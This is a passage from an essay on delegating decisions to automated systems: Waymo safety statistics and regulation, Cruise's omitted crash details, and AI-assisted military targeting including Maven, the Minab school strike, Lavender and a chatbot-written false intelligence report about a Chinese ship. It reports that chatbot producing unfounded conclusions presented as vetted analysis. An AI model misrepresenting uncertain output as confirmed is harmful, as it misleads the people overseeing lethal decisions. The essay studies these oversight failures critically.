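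Waymo's current rate in the city is 0.67, 90% below its own benchmark but only 47% below the lower one. The second comparison is unfair to Waymo because it counts slight injuries that human drivers often don't report. When Teoh and colleagues left out such cases, they found 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. It therefore looks safe to conclude that Waymo's rate is lower than that of human drivers, though the exact percentage is uncertain.

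Both benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, because those people are on its roads. A careful driver deciding whether to take one would compare it with her own driving, but she would have to be more than five times as safe as the average driver to beat an 82% reduction. The age of the cars seems to matter little. In a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles generally and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

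Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. This lowers the injury rate, because an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. It can't explain the whole reduction, since airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set them off are also down 82%. But if a one-mile ride requires a second mile driven empty, the reduction in injury crashes per mile of passenger travel falls from 82% to 64%. A fair comparison with human taxis would also count their empty miles.

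The results also come from a limited range of roads and weather. Analysts object that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's comparison excludes motorways and includes almost no driving in snow. It also doesn't show how safe other companies' cars are, and Waymo's competitors don't publish the mileage needed to calculate their crash rates.

### Too few miles to judge deaths

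Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths. In the IIHS data, human drivers in the study areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so one would expect about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would, by chance, have two or fewer about 6% of the time. At the national death rate, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, one would expect only three or four deaths.

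With numbers this small, one disputed case can change the result. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's method would count that crash regardless of fault. A reader who wants to know whether the software causes deaths would probably leave it out.

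How many more miles are needed depends on how much safer the cars are. If they cause 80% fewer fatal crashes, 500 million miles should be enough, because human drivers would have had about 11 fatal crashes over that distance and Waymo about two. At its recent pace of roughly 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach that total in the autumn of 2027. If the true reduction is 20%, it would take billions of miles.

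Simulations can supply some evidence sooner. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But replaying human crashes can't reveal crashes that only a machine would cause.

### How regulators review the record

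The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes since 2021. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), they must report a crash if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash caused, for example, a death, a hospital visit, an inflated airbag or a certain amount of damage.

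The company writes the crash report itself. In a July 2026 report published in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, Waymo says that a human driver making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then slid into a stationary Waymo. The public version omits the exact date and the street. Such reports are hard to turn into statistics. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records, found that these described only 977 separate incidents, and had to read the accounts one by one. IIHS president David Harkey says in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the reporting system "isn’t good enough" to continuously monitor a large expansion.

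If reports or complaints suggest a defect, NHTSA can open an investigation, which often ends in a recall. For a driverless car, a recall usually means new software, and the cars may stay in service throughout. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). States can go further. California, for example, requires permits for driverless taxis and can suspend them, which takes a whole fleet off its roads at once.

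The most important current investigation concerns Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. After incidents in Atlanta and Austin, Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said the new software was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*.

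Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so mandatory crash reports alone would not have revealed the problem. Austin's school district found many of the cases using cameras mounted on its buses. The episode also weakens a common argument for machines, that one correction fixes every car. If a correction fails, every car still has the fault, and people may have stopped looking for it.

### What Cruise left out

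A review fails if the record it relies on is incomplete. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software misjudged the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA described the collision but not the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with officials, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision, and in 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

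The omission hid the part of the event that mattered most for safety. The human driver caused the first impact, and a person at the taxi's wheel might not have avoided the second. But most people who had just hit a pedestrian would not drive on without checking where she was. Leaving out the dragging made the event look like bad luck rather than a fault that every Cruise car on the road might repeat.

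Penalties help, but a company that expects to lose its permit may still be tempted to withhold information. A regulator could instead require the car to send its video and sensor data directly to an independent archive after any serious crash. The regulator could then examine the evidence itself and use the company's account to help explain it.

### The argument from lives saved

If a machine harms fewer people than human drivers do, laws that require a human driver lead to injuries that the machine would have prevented. By Waymo's figures, average human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the 271.3 million miles its cars drove. Supporters of wide use also argue that regulators shouldn't wait until the cars are nearly perfect. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation modelled this choice and found that releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers would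 usually save more lives than waiting for much safer ones.

In a hypothetical region with 100 road deaths a year, cars available today would prevent 20 of them, and cars available in five years would prevent 80. Deploying today's cars would save 100 people over those five years. But if they provoked a backlash that delayed the better cars by two years, the delay would lead to 160 deaths, more than the early start prevented. Such a backlash is a real possibility, since Teoh and colleagues observe that two notorious crashes were enough to end the programmes at Uber and Cruise.

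A lower total can also hide a change in who gets hurt. If machines prevent 80 deaths and cause five that no human driver would have caused, those five people die because of a change that made everyone else safer. This would be most troubling if passengers got the benefits and pedestrians faced the new risks. So far, Waymo's figures show 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, but a regulator should check each group separately, particularly children near school buses.

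Passengers choose to ride in a driverless taxi, but pedestrians never agreed to share the street with one. They never agreed to share it with drunk drivers either, so their lack of consent can't by itself settle whether they should face driverless taxis or drunk drivers. It does give them a claim to a say in the decision through public institutions. San Francisco's officials had little say because state regulators issue the permits. The regulators approved a large expansion in August 2023 over the city's objections.

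A lack of accountability is easier to fix than a lack of consent. A court can imprison a human driver who kills someone through recklessness, but it cannot imprison software. The company can still pay compensation and lose its permit, and prosecutors can charge it or its managers if they lie. Since July 2026, California's police have been able to issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, which they previously had no clear way to do. Some bereaved families will still find a payment and a software update inadequate.

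Together, these replies support strict conditions on driverless cars much more strongly than they support requiring a human driver in every car. With that requirement, there would again be someone to blame, but on present evidence more people would be injured.

### Why these decisions are easier to delegate

Nearly everyone agrees that a good result is a patient whose heart starts beating again or a car that arrives without hitting anyone. Researchers can therefore count failures without first arguing about values, which they would have to do with criminal sentences. They can also see what happened in every case, whereas a bail court never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

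Frequent faults also show up quickly. At Waymo's recent pace, a fault that causes a crash once in ten million miles would cause one about every two and a half weeks. A fault that causes a crash once in 500 million miles could stay hidden for more than two years, so reviewing the record works better for frequent mistakes than for rare disasters.

Neither a driverless car nor an automatic defibrillator has to judge what a person deserves. Whether a defibrillator should deliver a shock doesn't depend on whether the patient is rich, honest or insured, and a car should brake for any pedestrian. A hearing would add nothing, because neither person has a case to make. A benefits system or a risk score, by contrast, uses a person's past to decide how an institution will treat her, and she may have an explanation that changes the decision.

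Driverless cars and automatic defibrillators must act too quickly for a person to approve each decision first, but speed alone would not justify delegating those decisions. For example, some weapons must also act within seconds, but their task is to decide whom to harm.

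## Military targeting with human approval

A warship's last defence against an incoming missile may be an automatic gun, such as the American Phalanx, which tracks the missile by radar and fires without an order. The crew switches it on in advance because the missile may be only seconds away. Commanders have more time to decide on most military targets. The buildings US forces bombed in Iran in 2026 were fixed targets, and the Pentagon says that human commanders decided on the strikes.

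These are decisions about human lives in the narrowest sense. The people they affect can't object beforehand, appeal afterwards or get anything back.

### From sensor data to a strike

Armed forces organise targeting differently, but a typical sequence looks like this:

1. Satellites, drones, radars and informants supply data, and analysts record in a database what each place is.
2. Software combines the data and picks out places or people that look like military targets.
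3. The software or an analyst puts them on a list of proposed targets.
4. Analysts check the identification, specialists estimate how many civilians a strike might harm, and lawyers advise.
5. A commander approves or rejects the strike.
6. After the strike, analysts assess what it hit.

People can catch a mistake at steps 4 and 5, before anyone is hurt, and learn from it at step 6. But the commander usually sees a summary instead of the original data. Her approval therefore depends on the check at step 4, which may depend on a database entry that somebody wrote years ago.

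The Pentagon's main targeting system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines many data sources and AI tools. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that it supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets, according to The New York Times (2026).

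### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with Maven's help. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds.

That doesn't mean anyone approved a strike in 86 seconds, because several teams can work in parallel. If *N* teams work around the clock and each considers one target at a time, the time available per target is 86.4 seconds × *N* for each day of review. The last column assumes that the teams had 28 days:

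| Review teams | Time per target, all in one day | Time per target over 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 40 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 6.7 hours |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 34 hours |

The true figures depend on how many teams there were and how early they started. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years but reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review the intelligence.

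The attackers in Iran created much of that time pressure themselves by choosing the date and the number of targets, unlike a ship's crew with seconds to respond to a missile somebody else fired. The attackers had a military reason to hit many sites at once, since a missile launcher that survives the first hour may move or fire back. That reason is much weaker for a building that has stood in the same place for years. If analysts had time to verify only 900 of 1,000 buildings, the commander could leave the other 100 for later.

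### What is known about the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children, and Iranian state media said 168. An Associated Press investigation found that at least one US missile hit the school, according to CP24's *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The UN mission also held the United States responsible, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", so the attackers either knew it was a school or misidentified it.

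Most of what is public about the cause comes from unnamed officials. People involved in the military's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Maven then recommended it as a target, and some staff at US Central Command, which ran the war, trusted the recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises these claims. The Los Angeles Times separately reported that staff had missed an intelligence analyst's note about the site and that the military's systems didn't share information, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

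Other sources blame people rather than AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military. These accounts are compatible, since people may have left the record out of date, the software may have based a recommendation on it, and other people may have approved that recommendation.

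Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played, The Next Web reported. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive part.

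The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November, despite demands from lawmakers since July. President Trump at first blamed Iran, according to The Intercept (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Pentagon officials stress that Maven doesn't select targets independently.

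### What an approver could have caught

If the unnamed officials are right, more review time would not by itself have saved the school. An officer who sees only the words "Revolutionary Guard facility" would approve the target whether the review took 86 seconds or an hour. As with the doctors who signed Cigna's refusals, human approval adds little unless the reviewer checks information the software didn't use or got wrong.

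In this case, analysts could have checked each site against a recent satellite image. If an analyst needed 20 minutes to compare old and new pictures of one site, checking 1,000 sites would take about 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 42 analysts. The real work might take longer, but a military able to strike 1,000 targets in a day could very likely arrange it beforehand.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes. Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It still can't correct the military's main databases, so someone has to act on its warnings for them to help.

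The review afterwards seems to have been weak too. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". An official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the school site (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Yet by early July the Pentagon hadn't asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the final stage of damage assessment, which the agency almost always carries out, according to CNN reporting in Egypt Independent.

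*America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* objects that nothing requires the military to pause and allow an independent audit after grave civilian harm. In Utah's acne pilot, by contrast, a severe side effect puts doctors back in charge of every prescription. An army can't stop fighting after every mistake, but it could stop accepting targets from the database involved until someone had rechecked them.

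### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Israel's machine-learning system Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender rated how likely residents of Gaza were to belong to an armed group, and that it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

According to these officers, the army knew from an early check that about 10% of the identifications were wrong. Some officers nevertheless spent only about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) notes that the magazine described the staff as a "rubber stamp".

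The army disputed this account. It told *The Guardian* that it doesn't use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently check whether each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

Both sides could be partly right, because a rule may require an independent examination that officers under pressure don't carry out. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If 10% were wrong, 3,700 people would be on the list wrongly. Checking the target's sex would catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone.

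To settle the dispute, an investigator would need records of how long officers spent on each name, what they looked at, and how many names they rejected. The number of rejections alone would not be enough, because an officer who rejected 10% of the names at random would match the reported error rate while approving 90% of the mistakes.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

One human check during the Iran war worked, though late. In September 2026, CNN reported, citing four unnamed people, that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that was "entirely false". *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary.

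An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to write this up as a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

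The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Officers learn to trust reports in the usual format because an analyst has normally weighed the sources. A report written by a chatbot can have the same format even if no one has weighed them. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always left out their uncertainty, but that AI makes it easier to feel confident without seeing where the data came from.

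The officials succeeded because they went back to the evidence. They also had time to do so because ships move slowly, and a confrontation with China probably attracts more attention than one building on a list of 1,000. Labelling every AI-written passage and linking each claim to its source would help the next reader check sooner. Schuler notes that the US military has no single standard for verifying AI-produced information.

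### Who answers for a hurried approval

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He considers a machine that learns and makes its own choices. Its designers can't foresee what it will do, the commander doesn't control its choices, and punishing it makes no sense. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

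Sparrow's reasoning about the gap in responsibility for autonomous weapons still applies when a person must approve each target. That person can be identified, but if she had 20 seconds to decide and was given a false label, she had little more control over the mistake than a commander who launches an autonomous weapon.

People can still be responsible, because somebody decided how many targets to strike, how many specialists to employ and how old a record could be. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that the failure to take precautions was so obvious that those involved could hardly deny intending or accepting the risk. The state is also responsible for what its forces do, whichever officer signed. The responsibility gap in Minab therefore seems to be due more to a lack of public information about people's decisions than to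 the machines.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, the nearest human operator may take the blame for a failure she could barely control, which protects the system and the organisation that built it. After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

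Hurried approval puts officers in this position. An army can tell the public that a human made the decision, then discipline the junior officer who made it. But Elish's argument shouldn't excuse everyone who signs. An officer who ignored a recent photograph of a playground deserves blame. To tell which officers deserve blame, the army would have to record what each approver saw, how long she had, and whether she could have refused without being penalized.

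### Dignity and the moment of deliberation

Other critics would object even if machines made fewer mistakes. Peter Asaro, a philosopher, argues in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that people must not delegate the authority to kill to an automated process. He thinks a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, wrote in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that a human should make any decision to use lethal force and take on the moral weight of each life lost. He added that handing this over to machines removes a moment of deliberation.

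By this standard, the check that *+972* described is hardly better than no check, because an officer who confirms only that a target is male has not considered whether this particular man should die. The argument therefore supports slow approval much more than approval in general.

The weakness of Asaro's argument is that ordinary warfare often fails the same test. A soldier who fires artillery at a map reference doesn't consider the people there one by one, and their deaths are no less terrible because a human aimed. Asaro could reply that one bad practice doesn't justify another. A harder objection is that if a machine would kill 50 civilians where human commanders would kill 100, insisting on human deliberation leads to 50 more deaths, and the people who die as a result might reasonably have preferred the machine.

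In Minab, dignity and accuracy pointed the same way. Nobody could have weighed the children's lives without first finding out that children were there.

### Control without a signature for each strike

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes two conditions that human control should meet. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects.

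Neither condition requires someone to approve each action. A ship's automatic gun may meet both if the crew understands it and switches it on only where a fast object heading for the ship is almost certainly a missile. A targeting system can fail both even if a person approves every strike. If the unnamed officials are right, the process in Minab responded to an old database entry rather than to the school that stood there, so it failed the tracking condition. If staff trusted Maven without knowing how old its information was, the process probably failed the tracing condition too.

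This account gives a better explanation of why the approval didn't work than a simple demand for a human in the loop does, but it is hard to apply as a rule. An inspector can check whether an officer signed, but it is much harder to say how much understanding is enough when a platform draws on dozens of databases that nobody fully knows.

### Could machines obey the laws of war better?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, has long argued that military robots could behave better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he points out that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain, and that it doesn't act from fear or revenge. He also cites a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians.

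People under pressure make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. A Navy investigation found that the ship's system had recorded the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending as if to attack. The system's data was right, and a rule that blocked firing at a climbing aircraft might have saved the people on board.

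Arkin's argument resembles the argument that driverless cars save lives, but the evidence for it is far weaker. Waymo publishes its crashes, so researchers can compare them with those of human drivers, while armies publish little. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, examined the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that the software reduced civilian harm, which increased. The software may not have caused the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017. Today's AI is also much more capable, but supporters can't yet point to a war in which AI made civilians safer.

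A lower error rate might not reduce the number of wrongful strikes. Suppose an army without AI strikes 100 targets and 2% are mistakes. If AI halves the error rate to 1% but lets the army strike 1,000 targets, the number of wrongful strikes rises from two to ten. Faster targeting can easily lead to more bombing, whereas a driverless car doesn't make people take ten times as many trips.

Arkin's most useful proposal is an "ethical governor", a part of the software that can block an attack if it would break the rules. It does not need the power to start one. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are civilian, and that the software flags 16 of these and 5% of the other 980. Analysts then have 65 sites to study. At two hours each, that takes 130 hours instead of the 2,000 needed for the whole list. The four civilian sites that the software misses would still need the ordinary check, but the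 analysts could spend their time where mistakes are most likely. The new warnings in Maven are a step towards this. A false alarm may let a real missile launcher survive, but the commander can look again and strike later.

### Rules that stop at the weapon

The main US policy is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most weapons that would choose and attack targets themselves. The exceptions include supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks.

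The directive governs weapons, so a platform that recommends targets to people largely falls outside it. In 2026 the Pentagon moved to use such platforms more widely. Schuler reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January strategy aims for an "AI-first" force and includes AI support up to "kill chain execution". The Pentagon's general principles still require staff to exercise appropriate judgment. In the autumn Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee drones and AI. Anthropic broke with the Pentagon over what it saw as inadequate safeguards on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

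The draft text from UN talks on autonomous weapons would also leave out Maven and Lavender, because an officer approves the strike. It defined an autonomous weapon as one that identifies or selects a target and attacks it without human intervention. Governments have discussed the subject since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any state can block a decision because consensus is required. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with 15 abstentions. Negotiators had a mandate to prepare elements of a possible agreement for a review conference in November 2026.

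The clearest agreement is on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them, but their statement doesn't cover the information behind that decision. Supporters of human control often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose computers reported five American missiles in 1983. Malvisi (2026), in *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, explains that Petrov refused to report a confirmed attack because a real first strike would have involved hundreds of missiles or more. He was under great time pressure, but he had a reason for doubt that didn't come from the computer. A leader reading several polished reports might have no such reason if AI wrote them all from the same mistaken source.

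On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he wants a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. A general promise of human control would require nothing new of the Pentagon, which already says its commanders decide. Disclosure and independent checks would require more, because someone outside the chain of command could then find out what information was available to the people who approved the strike on the school.
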